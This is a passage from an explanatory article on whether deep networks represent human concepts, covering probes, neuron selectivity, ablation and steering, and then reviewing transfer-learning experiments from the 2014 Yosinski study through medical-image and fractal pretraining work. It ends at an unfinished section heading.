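# Whether deep networks represent human concepts, and what transferable features show

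## What it means for a network to represent a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through several layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training task, but training determines what the numbers in the middle stand for, by adjusting the network's internal weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards whether the numbers correspond to human concepts, such as "dog", "curve" or "Colorado". A related question is whether what a network learns on one task is general enough to use for another, as one might expect of a detector for curves.

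*Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short reference page from AI Impacts, calls it an open question to what extent networks learn concepts that humans can understand. The question is hard partly because "the network has the concept of a dog" can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may be no evidence for another.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A toy network can illustrate the basic terms. Its input is a picture of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and its task is to tell whether the picture gets darker from left to right. Its middle layer has two neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Neuron A has the weights 1, −1 and 0, so it subtracts the middle pixel from the left one. Neuron B has the weights 0, 1 and −1, so it subtracts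 the right pixel from the middle one. For the picture (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the neurons' outputs, called activations, are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. For the mirror image, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), both totals are negative, so both activations are zero.

A layer with two neurons produces two activations for each picture, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper. For example, one picture lands at (0.4, 0.3) and its mirror image at (0, 0). The plane containing these points is the layer's activation space. A layer of a thousand neurons has an activation space of a thousand dimensions, which can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

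A direction in activation space is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's activations. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. In the toy network, neither neuron tracks the darkening of the whole picture, since each compares only two neighbouring pixels. The last layer uses the direction with weights 1 and 1. It adds A to B and outputs "darker" if the sum is above 0.5. For the first picture the sum is 0.7, so the output is "darker". The sum mostly tracks the darkening of the whole picture, but the picture (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) has a sum of 0.8 and also produces the output "darker", although its two ends are equally bright.

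Real networks are far larger. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines language models with between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons each. In these models, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block, which transforms the activations at each position in the text separately. The blocks pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an MLP block applies its nonlinear step (replacing negatives with zero, for instance) to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status there. The residual stream's individual coordinates have no such status, so a concept stored there may lie along any direction.

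Here, a human concept is a category or property that people can name, or at least recognise and apply consistently to new cases. A feature is a property of the input that a layer computes, in whatever form the layer stores it. This definition leaves open whether a feature matches any human concept. Some researchers use "feature" more narrowly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hold that features correspond to directions, while Barez and colleagues reserve the term for structures in activation space that both predict a concept and affect the network's behaviour.

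### Four claims

Someone who says a network has the concept of a dog may mean that the concept can be read from its activations, that some neuron or direction is selective for it, that the network uses it, or that other networks and people share it.

Researchers test readability with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. They run labelled pictures through the network, record one layer's activations for each, and fit the probe to predict the label from them. A linear probe for dogs computes *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a constant, and answers "dog" when the result is positive. Fitting it amounts to finding a direction that separates dogs from everything else. High accuracy on new pictures means that the information is in the layer, but the network may not use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues,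 2026) describes a vision network trained only to sort objects into categories. A linear probe can recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the output layer, even though pose is irrelevant to the task. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, or by learning to compute the concept itself rather than reading it from the layer, so careful studies add controls.

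Selectivity is a stronger requirement. A probe may draw on a thousand neurons that individually have little to do with dogs, whereas a selective neuron or direction responds to dogs and to little else. Many neurons are far from selective. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated to make it fire strongly contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle quality shared by the cats and cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are also common in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. A popular explanation is superposition, in which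 a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Selectivity also comes in degrees. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to particular diagnoses in emergency-department records, using TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On the paper's scale, a neuron scores 1 if it is associated with only one diagnosis. Most neurons showed negligible selectivity, and the highest score was 0.73.

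Whether the network uses the concept is a causal question, so researchers have to change the network's activations and see how its output changes. One method is ablation, which removes the activation of a neuron or along a direction. Setting neuron A in the toy network to zero on the first picture lowers the sum from 0.7 to 0.3 and changes the answer to no. The other method is steering, which adds to the activations along a chosen direction. Adding 0.3 to each neuron on the mirror image raises the sum to 0.6, and the network now classifies a picture that gets lighter as one that gets darker. In language models, researchers often find the direction to add by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Barez and colleagues describe such a direction for refusal, which researchers can use to make a model more or less likely to decline a request.

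*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which removes a neuron by setting its activation to zero, from mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over the training data. If the neuron's activation is rarely zero, zero ablation gives later layers an abnormal input, and performance can fall for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. For this reason, the experiments in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replace the activation with the value the same neuron took in another run of the model.

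*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in number puzzles. Certain neurons appeared to commit the model to a digit in a particular cell once only one digit could go there. The experimenters collected 1,000 positions with two such cells open at once and mean-ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell barely changed. The small change in the other cell makes the experiment persuasive, because damage to almost any part of a network will make something worse.

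An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged proves less than one that changes it, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route, as Barez and colleagues note. Successful steering does not show that a direction contains only one concept, because steering along it may alter several features at once.

Finally, showing that networks share a concept requires comparing them. Dravid and colleagues ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They kept the pairs of neurons in which each was the other's closest match. Larger models had more matched neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total, and untrained networks had few. Matched neurons could respond to something people have no word for, so a claim about human concepts also needs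 evidence about how people sort the same cases.

### A neuron that fires on dogs

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a dog, and finds a neuron that fires on 90 of the dog pictures and 30 of the others. Its recall, the share of dog pictures it fires on, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on dog pictures, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The researcher might call this the dog neuron.

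The neuron scores well on readability. A probe using only this neuron would classify 960 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, although always answering "no dog" would get 900 right.

The evidence that the neuron is selective for dogs is only partial, since a quarter of its firings are on something else. If the 30 exceptions are wolves and foxes, the neuron may respond to a slightly wider category than "dog". If they are car fronts, it is polysemantic. If they are lawns and leads, it could be responding to the usual surroundings of dogs rather than to dogs themselves. The 75% precision also depends on how many of the photographs show dogs. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 did, a neuron with the same response rates would fire on about 9 dogs and 33 other things, and its precision would be 21%.

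The counts don't show whether the network uses the neuron's signal, because the researcher only watched the network run. The figures of 90 and 30 would be the same even if every weight leading out of the neuron were zero and nothing downstream received its signal. To test whether the network uses the neuron, she would have to ablate it and see whether the network got worse at dogs while staying as good at cats and cars. The result is hard to predict from the neuron's selectivity. According to the summary in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), Morcos and colleagues ablated units and found that a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict its contribution to generalisation, while Zhou and colleagues found that the accuracy of particular classes did depend heavily on a few units. The two results are compatible, but neither justifies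 inferring that a neuron matters for recognising dogs because it fires on them.

As for sharing, one neuron in one network has no bearing on it.

### Grandmother cells and distributed patterns

The idea of a cell for each concept comes from neuroscience. In the 1960s Jerome Lettvin imagined a brain cell that responds to a person's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed something similar. Recordings from people with epilepsy later revealed cells somewhat like this. The best known responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Cells of this type are very selective but not exclusive. On average they respond to 1–3% of the pictures shown, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*.

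Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted a local scheme, with one computing element per entity, with a distributed one, in which each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element takes part in many patterns. They saw a practical advantage in the distributed scheme. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically tend to predict that gorillas do too, because the changed connections serve both. Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, went further and rejected the idea that single units mean roughly what words mean. On his account, units are "subconceptual", and only complex patterns of activity over many of them have the meaning of a conscious concept.

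Neither scheme specifies when a pattern counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, found four requirements in use across their fields: an internal state should carry information about something, the information should be relevant to the system's goals, it should be in a format the rest of the system could read, and the system should actually use it. Computer scientists often require only the first. The retina meets that requirement because it carries information about the identity of objects, but the information is so tangled that the brain needs many further stages to extract it. Philosophers and some neuroscientists tend to require that the system use the information. For example, part of the evidence that one brain region represents faces is that electrically stimulating it produces face-like perceptions and damage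 to it impairs face recognition.

Philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. If correlation alone determined what a neuron represents, a neuron that fires for dogs and for 30 photographs of other things would represent "dog, or one of those 30 other things", and would never be wrong. Those 30 firings count as mistakes only if there is some reason, such as the network's task or how later layers use the signal, to say the neuron's function is to detect dogs. None of this requires each concept to have its own neuron, or the network's concepts to resemble ours. Much of the disagreement is about those separate claims.

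Some researchers hold that single neurons represent concepts, and that close study of a neuron can usually reveal what it detects. Others think concepts are represented by directions across many neurons, and expect individual neurons to be hard to interpret even when the directions are clear. More sceptical researchers hold that a network's representations do not divide into separate concepts at all. Proponents of natural abstraction argue that the structure of the world favours certain categories, on which many different learners, including humans, will converge. Some researchers expect networks to learn useful concepts that people do not have.

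## The 2014 experiments on how well features transfer

Researchers can test whether a network has learned something more general than its own task by building a network for a different task on top of some of its layers. Engineers were already doing this in 2014, mostly to save data, since a network trained on a large collection of photographs could be reused for a task with few labelled pictures. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this practice to measure how well features transfer.

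The experiments started from a difference between the first and last layers of networks trained on photographs. The first layer nearly always learns some neurons that respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle (called Gabor filters) and others that respond to a patch of a particular colour. This happens whether the network learns to classify images or to model them without labels, and practitioners who see anything else suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. The last layer depends on the task. In a classifier with 500 classes, it has one neuron for each class, and a neuron for Siamese cats has no obvious use in a network that classifies trucks.

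Yosinski and colleagues call the first-layer features general and the last-layer features specific. They wanted to know where in the network features change from general to specific, and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

### The design

Yosinski et al. define the features learned on task A as general to the extent that a network can use them for task B. They made the two tasks from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. They divided the classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and repeated the experiment with four different random divisions.

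The network had eight layers and closely followed AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that the network applied each detector to a small patch at every position in the image. In the last three, every neuron took input from the whole layer below. One network, baseA, learned task A, and another, baseB, learned task B.

For each *n* from 1 to 7, the experimenters then copied the first *n* layers of a base network into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. In some runs they froze the copied layers, keeping their weights fixed, and in others they fine-tuned them, training them along with the rest.

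| Network | Source of the first *n* layers | During training on B, these layers are |
|---|---|---|
| BnB | baseB | frozen |
| BnB+ | baseB | fine-tuned |
| AnB | baseA | frozen |
| AnB+ | baseA | fine-tuned |

AnB is the transfer network. If A3B, with three copied layers, does as well as baseB, then the third-layer features are general, at least for these two tasks. BnB is the control, and most of the experiment's findings depend on it. It keeps a network's own lower layers and retrains the rest for the same task.

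### How the control separates two causes of loss

AnB could do worse than baseB because A's features do not suit B, or because splitting the network itself hurts performance. All eight layers of the original network trained together, so the neurons in layer 4 may be useful only to the particular layer 5 neurons that trained with them. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. Freezing layer 4 and retraining everything above it from random weights may not produce a network that works as well.

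BnB suffers from the cut but not from a change of task, because its frozen features came from B. This allows a simple subtraction:

- loss from broken co-adaptation = accuracy of baseB − accuracy of BnB
- loss from specificity = accuracy of BnB − accuracy of AnB

The following round numbers are invented to show how this works.

| | Cut in the middle | Cut near the top |
|---|---|---|
| baseB | 60% | 60% |
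| BnB | 52% | 59% |
| AnB | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from broken co-adaptation | 8 points | 1 point |
| Loss from specificity | 2 points | 9 points |

Without the control, the two cuts would look the same, since each costs the transfer network 10 points.

The loss in BnB can be treated as a failure of training because the upper layers that the experimenters threw away work well with its frozen features. Those layers gave baseB its full accuracy, so if the retrained network does worse, training has failed to find them or anything as good. Nobody knows how well any upper layers could sort B's classes using the frozen features in AnB, because the discarded upper layers of baseA sorted A's classes. The subtraction therefore assumes that the cut lowers AnB's accuracy about as much as BnB's, which seems reasonable but is not tested by the experiment.

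### Results layer by layer

The top prediction of baseB was correct for 62.5% of the test images, compared with 57.5% for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. BaseB probably scored higher because it had only half as many classes to choose from.

With one or two layers copied and frozen, BnB matched baseB's accuracy and AnB came very close. Most people would have expected this for layer 1, which detects edges and colours, but it was less obvious that layer 2 would also be general. AnB's accuracy dropped slightly with three layers copied and further with four to seven.

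The control shows that the cause of the drop changes with depth. BnB also lost accuracy at layers 3 to 6, especially at layers 4 and 5, so broken co-adaptation accounts for most of AnB's loss at layers 3 to 5. At layers 6 and 7, BnB was nearly back to the base level while AnB was not, so AnB's loss there comes mainly from features that had specialised in A's classes.

With the first seven layers copied, AnB's accuracy was about 8 points below baseB's. It was still about 54% on 500 classes that the copied layers had never been trained to recognise, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. So features are specific to a task only to some degree, and even those just below the output were largely reusable for a similar task.

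With fine-tuning, BnB+ performed about as well as baseB, so the performance lost by splitting the network was recovered once the lower layers could be trained again. AnB+ did better than baseB, by 1.6 percentage points on average over all seven depths and by 2.1 points when the network kept at least five layers from A. This surprised the experimenters, because people usually transferred features when the new dataset was too small to train on alone, but B had 645,000 images. Each training run took 450,000 steps of 256 images, or nearly 180 passes through B, and the benefit of starting from A remained at the end.

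Longer training accounts for only a few tenths of a point of AnB+'s gain over baseB. AnB+ had trained for twice as long as baseB, counting the time spent on A. But BnB+ had trained for just as long as AnB+, and AnB+ still beat it by 1.4 points on average, or 1.7 points with five or more layers kept. The control does not show why A's layers help, which later experiments investigated.

These gains are averaged over several depths because there were only a few runs at each depth, as each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor. Yosinski and colleagues point out that the results for layers 5, 6 and 7 were almost identical even though each run started with different random upper layers, so repeated runs would probably have given similar results.

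### Why the middle layers are hard to separate

Yosinski and colleagues say performance recovers near the top because little is left to relearn, since a network with six or seven frozen layers has only one or two new ones to train. Their experiment does not show what the co-adaptation in the middle layers consists of, but some other experiments help explain it.

Layers trained together shape one another, even at the bottom of the network, and freezing a layer prevents it from adjusting in this way. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) describes an experiment with AlexNet's convolutional layers. The experimenters first trained only layer 1 for 80 passes through the data, with layers 2 to 5 fixed at random weights, until its features had almost stopped changing. They then trained all five layers together for another 120 passes, and the first-layer features improved significantly.

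Separately trained networks also seem to differ most in their middle layers. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of nearly the same design on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then paired the neurons of one network with those of another by correlating their activations. The average match was best at layers 1 and 5 and worst at layer 4, and Li and colleagues suggest a possible link with the 2014 result. If each training run settles on its own arrangement in the middle layers, that could explain why a run that can change only the upper layers has trouble rebuilding one. The two results fit only loosely, however, because layer 5 matched well between networks but was one of the two layers where the 2014 control lost the most accuracy.

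The upper layers may depend more on the format of the features below them than on their content. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a simple connecting layer, which recombines the activations at each position in the image. When the two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the joined network's error was at most about 3 percentage points higher, wherever they made the cut. The error increased much more when the lower layers were untrained, especially for cuts higher up, so the connecting layer alone does not explain how well the trained networks worked together.

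Upper layers can therefore use lower layers they never trained with, if something translates between them. Bansal and colleagues used ResNets, a later design than AlexNet, so their result does not settle what happened in the 2014 experiments. But it supports the reading that BnB lost accuracy because several upper layers are hard to retrain from scratch, rather than because the frozen features could work only with the upper layers they were originally trained with.

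### Less similar tasks and random weights

Random halves of ImageNet's classes give very similar tasks. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog and 13 of the cat family, so each half usually gets dozens of dog breeds and six or seven kinds of cat. Features that help tell terriers apart in A will also help in B. To test transfer between less similar tasks, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other.

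In the reviews from NIPS, the conference that published *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, one referee objected that such choices made the paper "a bit empirical". The authors replied that ImageNet's hierarchy of classes had left them little choice. Its only two large groups without overlap were artefacts, with 522 classes, and organisms, with 410. They placed the other 68 classes by hand, counting pizza and bagels as man-made and strawberries and volcanoes as natural.

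Transfer between these two sets was much worse. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves, and the gap between the two kinds of split widened as the experimenters froze more layers. This is roughly as expected, since a network trained on the man-made set never has to tell one animal from another. The published results for this split include no BnB control, so the loss cannot be divided exactly between the two causes. But the control had almost recovered at layer 7 in the main experiment, so most of the loss presumably comes from specificity.

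The remaining comparison was with untrained layers. Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that, in small networks on a small dataset, random filters worked almost as well as trained ones. If that were true of AlexNet, successful transfer would be poor evidence that the copied layers had learned anything general. Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers of frozen random weights and was close to chance with three or more. Features from the dissimilar task gave far higher accuracy than random weights.

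This is good evidence that the transferred features contain something learned, but the near-chance scores may understate how well random weights can perform. The network with three random layers failed to converge, and the experimenters thought that different layer sizes or starting weights might have given much better results. Their networks also differed in several ways from those of Jarrett and colleagues.

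### Generality depends on the tasks, the network and the data

The same depth of AlexNet cost 8 points in one comparison and 25 in the other, so it makes little sense to say that layer 7 is specific without saying to what. Both comparisons also stayed within a single collection of photographs. Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016), in *Neural Dataset Generality*, criticised the 2014 study on this ground, arguing that tasks A and B were so alike that the networks were bound to learn features that transferred between them. They proposed treating generality as a relation between two datasets:

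generality of dataset 1 for dataset 2 = (accuracy on 2 after training first on 1) ÷ (accuracy on 2 from a random start)

The value also depends on how many layers remain free to learn. A value of 1 or more means that the borrowed layers do not reduce accuracy. For the random halves of ImageNet with seven frozen layers, the value is about 0.87 (54.5/62.5). The ratio can differ in the two directions because a varied dataset may provide most of the features that a simple one needs, but not vice versa. Even features from varied photographs can be inadequate for other images, however. Venkatesan and colleagues report that, on a set of colonoscopy images, a simple classifier using features from a large network trained on everyday photographs did worse than a three-layer network trained from scratch.

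The 2014 experiments also used only one architecture. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, repeated the procedure, including the controls, on a very different kind of network. Their network had four hidden layers of equal width and learned to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square region. Each position of the charge was a separate task. Layers 1 and 2 were general and layer 4 was highly specific, as the 2014 results would suggest.

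How well layer 3 transferred depended on the width of the network. With 8 neurons per layer, moving the frozen layers to the new task made the error about 64 times that of the same-task control. With 16 neurons per layer, it was about 18 times. Magill and colleagues saw possible signs of fragile co-adaptation only in the narrowest networks, and fine-tuned transfer brought no gain. The change from general to specific therefore also appeared in these networks, but the other two main findings of 2014 mostly did not. These were small networks learning a smooth mathematical function, so they are weak evidence about large image classifiers, but they show that co-adaptation and the fine-tuning gain do not occur in every deep network.

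The training data also affect how well features transfer. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 image classifiers, then fitted linear probes to their layers using datasets the classifiers had not been trained on. In 39 of the classifiers, the probe near the output had less than 80% of the accuracy of the probe at the best layer, while in 4 there was practically no loss. The loss was smaller when the classifiers were trained on more classes, sharper images, or randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. Training on these copies raised the late probe's accuracy from 64% to 78% of the best probe's, on average. A network's later layers are evidently more specific when its training data are less varied.

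Most current models are transformers. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted probes throughout 15 vision models and 9 language models. In the vision models, the best features most often came from the last layer. But the benefit of taking features from elsewhere grew as the new task became harder for the model, and the best features came from earlier in the model as the experimenters corrupted the test images more severely. In the language models, the best features lay between about 50% and 70% of the way through. After fine-tuning on the new task, the accuracy of a vision model's probes rose steadily towards the last layers. These results fit a gradual change from general to specific features, although probing cannot detect broken co-adaptation because it leaves the trained network intact.

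The edge detectors behave less predictably in transformers than in AlexNet. *IRIS* (2026) measures how strongly each layer of several vision transformers encodes the orientation of edges. In DINO, the model that generalised best to other tasks, this encoding peaked around the middle of the network and then faded gradually. In AIMv2-L, which generalised worst, it fell sharply early in the network. MAE encoded orientation strongly through to the last layer but generalised almost as badly as AIMv2-L, so keeping this information is evidently not enough to make a network's features useful for other tasks.

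### Transferable features and human concepts

Yosinski and colleagues measured the accuracy of whole networks. They did not ask what any neuron in layers 2 to 7 responds to, or whether any feature matches a category that people use. Some of them studied individual neurons the following year. For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015), they built a program that displays every activation in a nearly identical network while someone moves objects in front of a webcam.

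Some neurons in layers 4 and 5 appeared to detect faces, text, flowers and fruit, although ImageNet has no class for faces. One neuron in layer 5 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions. Another responded most strongly to dog faces but also to the flowers on a blanket. The nine images that activated it most would not have revealed its response to flowers. These were informal observations, made before researchers had methods such as Network Dissection for scoring neurons against labelled concepts.

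Layers 4 and 5 are also where the 2014 control lost the most accuracy. So a layer can contain neurons that seem to detect nameable things, and it can still be hard to train later layers on top of it when it is frozen.

Successful transfer also does not show that a layer contains human concepts. Like a probe, the new layers can extract useful information from any mixture of activations, even if no single neuron in it makes sense to a person. Magill and colleagues, for example, could interpret the general first layer they found only by looking for directions that combined many neurons. Two of these directions gave the position of a point in the square, and the others together marked out its corners, walls and centre.

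## What is carried over when features transfer

In a 2014 experiment, networks that started with layers copied from a network trained on another task, and were then trained further, ended up more accurate than networks that started from random weights. The controls did not show why. The first task may have taught the network to detect things like fur, wheels and faces, which the second task could use again. Copied layers might also help because their weights are a good size for training and their lowest layers suit the statistics of photographs in general. Later experimenters tried to separate these explanations by removing something from pretraining (training on an earlier task) and measuring how much of the benefit remained.

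### When training from scratch catches up

Sometimes the benefit of pretraining disappears with enough training. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared networks that started from ImageNet weights with networks that started from random ones. All were trained to find objects in COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Scores are in average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and locating them accurately. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained network scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3.

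This result seems to conflict with the lasting gain reported in 2014. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that learning to classify ImageNet photographs teaches a network little about exact positions, which matter a great deal for finding objects. The fact that a network trained from scratch can catch up does not show that the pretrained features were trivial, because it may learn similar features if it trains for long enough on 118,000 photographs.

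With 10,000 COCO images, the two kinds of network still tied, at 26.0 and 25.9. With 1,000 images, the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the one trained from scratch scored 3.5, and a search for better training settings raised the latter's score only to 5.4. Both networks fitted the 1,000 training images equally well, but the one trained from scratch did much worse on new images. So pretraining not only made training easier but also gave the network something about photographs that it could not learn from 1,000 examples.

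### Weight scale and image statistics

Medical images are a harder test for the idea that networks reuse categories, since they contain no dogs or cars. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They measured the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one. For ResNet-50, a standard large image classifier, this was 96.4% when training started from random weights and 96.7% when it started from ImageNet weights. Much smaller networks gained little or nothing from ImageNet weights. With only 5,000 photographs, ImageNet weights helped ResNet-50 more, raising the figure from 92.2% to 94.6%.

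They then destroyed the features and kept only the scale of the weights, by drawing new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. In the toy network from earlier, a similar operation would be to shuffle the middle layer's two 1s, two −1s and two 0s, so that neither neuron would be likely to compare neighbouring pixels any more. Networks with these weights still learned much faster than networks with ordinary random weights. With 10,000 retina photographs they reached 94.4%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary random weights and 94.8% for the full pretrained ones. The full gain from pretraining was therefore only 1.5 points, and about three quarters of it needed no pretrained features.

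Raghu and colleagues found feature reuse mostly in the lowest layers. Copying only the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed, and edge detectors generated from a formula worked just as well as the copied ones. Edge detectors are not always needed. One of the small networks learned none when it trained on retina photographs from scratch, and when it started with those copied from a network trained on ImageNet, training erased some of them. In *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, Huang, Pan and Lei (2019) applied the 2014 method to radar images and concluded that findings from ordinary photographs only partly hold for them.

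*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) attributes more of the benefit of transfer to feature reuse. In its experiments, pretrained weights changed little during fine-tuning, especially where transfer helped most. Small changes alone are weak evidence of reuse, because Raghu and colleagues saw that the lowest layers of large networks also change little when they start from random weights. But the link between small changes and large gains is harder to explain without some reuse.

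Weights can pick up subtler properties than scale from data. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) looked for such properties in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* They pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, after assigning each photograph a class at random. A network can memorise such labels, but it cannot learn from them what a dog is. After pretraining, the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size to remove the effect that Raghu and colleagues had found. The pretrained networks still often learned a second set of photographs faster than networks with fresh random weights.

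The explanation lies in how small patches of an image vary. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so patches vary a lot in some directions, such as the whole patch getting lighter, and little in others. These directions are the principal components of the data. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for inputs with a normal distribution, training on random labels makes the first layer's weights vary along the same directions, and they found that this approximately holds for real photographs. In a simple network, new random filters with the same pattern of variation as the trained ones reproduced almost the whole gain in speed.

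The researchers could even skip pretraining and calculate starting weights from the photographs. In a network with three convolutional layers, this raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%, but after 1,000 steps the advantage was only 3 points. In their opening example, the networks pretrained on random labels ended with lower accuracy on real labels than those trained from scratch. Image statistics of this kind explain faster learning much better than a lasting gain in accuracy.

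### Pretraining on fractals

Training on random labels removes the categories but keeps the photographs. In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) removed the photographs too. They generated a million images of fractals, patterns that a computer draws by repeatedly applying randomly chosen transformations to a point and marking where it lands each time. Each class of fractal had its own set of transformations. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell 1,000 classes apart, or 10,000 in a larger version, and then fine-tuned it on photographs.

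The table shows how much of ImageNet's benefit remained with the larger fractal set and, in results from Raghu and colleagues, with only the scale of the weights kept. The last column is the gain from each of these starting points divided by the gain from ImageNet.

| Target task | From scratch | Stripped-down start | ImageNet start | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 10,000 images | 93.3 | 94.4 (scale only) | 94.8 | 73% |
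| Retina, 50,000 images | 95.3 | 95.5 (scale only) | 95.7 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 94.1 (fractals) | 96.8 | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 77.3 (fractals) | 84.6 | 67% |
| Pascal VOC | 58.9 | 73.6 (fractals) | 85.8 | 55% |

The retina shares are rough, since they come from differences of 1.5 points or less. In the fractal experiments, a network that had never seen a photograph obtained more than half of the benefit of ImageNet on three sets of photographs, so a large gain from transfer does not show that the network has learned any category of object. The gain does not require a million images either, since *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of 1,000 fractal images that works as well as the original collection, or better.

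ImageNet's categories might matter for the remaining third to a half. Kataoka and colleagues attribute ImageNet's lead on CIFAR-100 and Pascal VOC to the animals and tools that those datasets share with it. The fractal network did better on some classes with repeating patterns, such as keyboards and maple trees.

Freezing layers shows more clearly what the fractal network had learned. The experimenters fine-tuned the smaller version on CIFAR-10, freezing different numbers of its five blocks of layers. Accuracy was 93.4% with none frozen, 92.0% with two, 82.7% with four and 49.4% with all five. The lower layers therefore transferred to photographs with little loss, but the upper ones did not. In 2014, by contrast, the network with seven of its eight layers frozen lost only 8 points on new classes of photograph. The networks and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but upper layers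 trained on photographs evidently contain something useful for other photographs that upper layers trained on fractals lack.

### What low-level structure leaves unexplained

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to separate visual features from low-level statistics in one experiment. They cut each picture in the new task into equal squares and shuffled them at random. Large squares may leave an eye or a wheel intact, but they break up the arrangement of a face. When each square is a single pixel, only the picture's collection of colours is left. They compared two ResNet-50s on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. One had been pretrained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other started from random weights.

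Without shuffling, pretraining helped most on photographs, as expected if features are reused. It also raised accuracy on clip art from 57.9% to 74.3%. As the shuffled squares became smaller, both networks got worse, and the pretrained network's relative lead in accuracy on photographs and clip art shrank. Most of that lead must therefore have depended on intact visual structure. But the pretrained network kept learning at a fairly steady speed while the other slowed drastically, so the gain in speed apparently did not need recognisable features.

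Snapshots from pretraining also suggest that speed and accuracy have different causes, and that what makes training fast develops before the features that improve accuracy on similar images. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from successive snapshots, the gain in speed levelled off after about 10 passes through ImageNet, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about pass 60.

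These results rule out the view that transfer depends only on well-scaled weights and pixel statistics, but they don't show that the reused features represent object categories. A detector for fur or a curved outline would also stop working if the pixels were scrambled.

### Why the best layer is often in the middle

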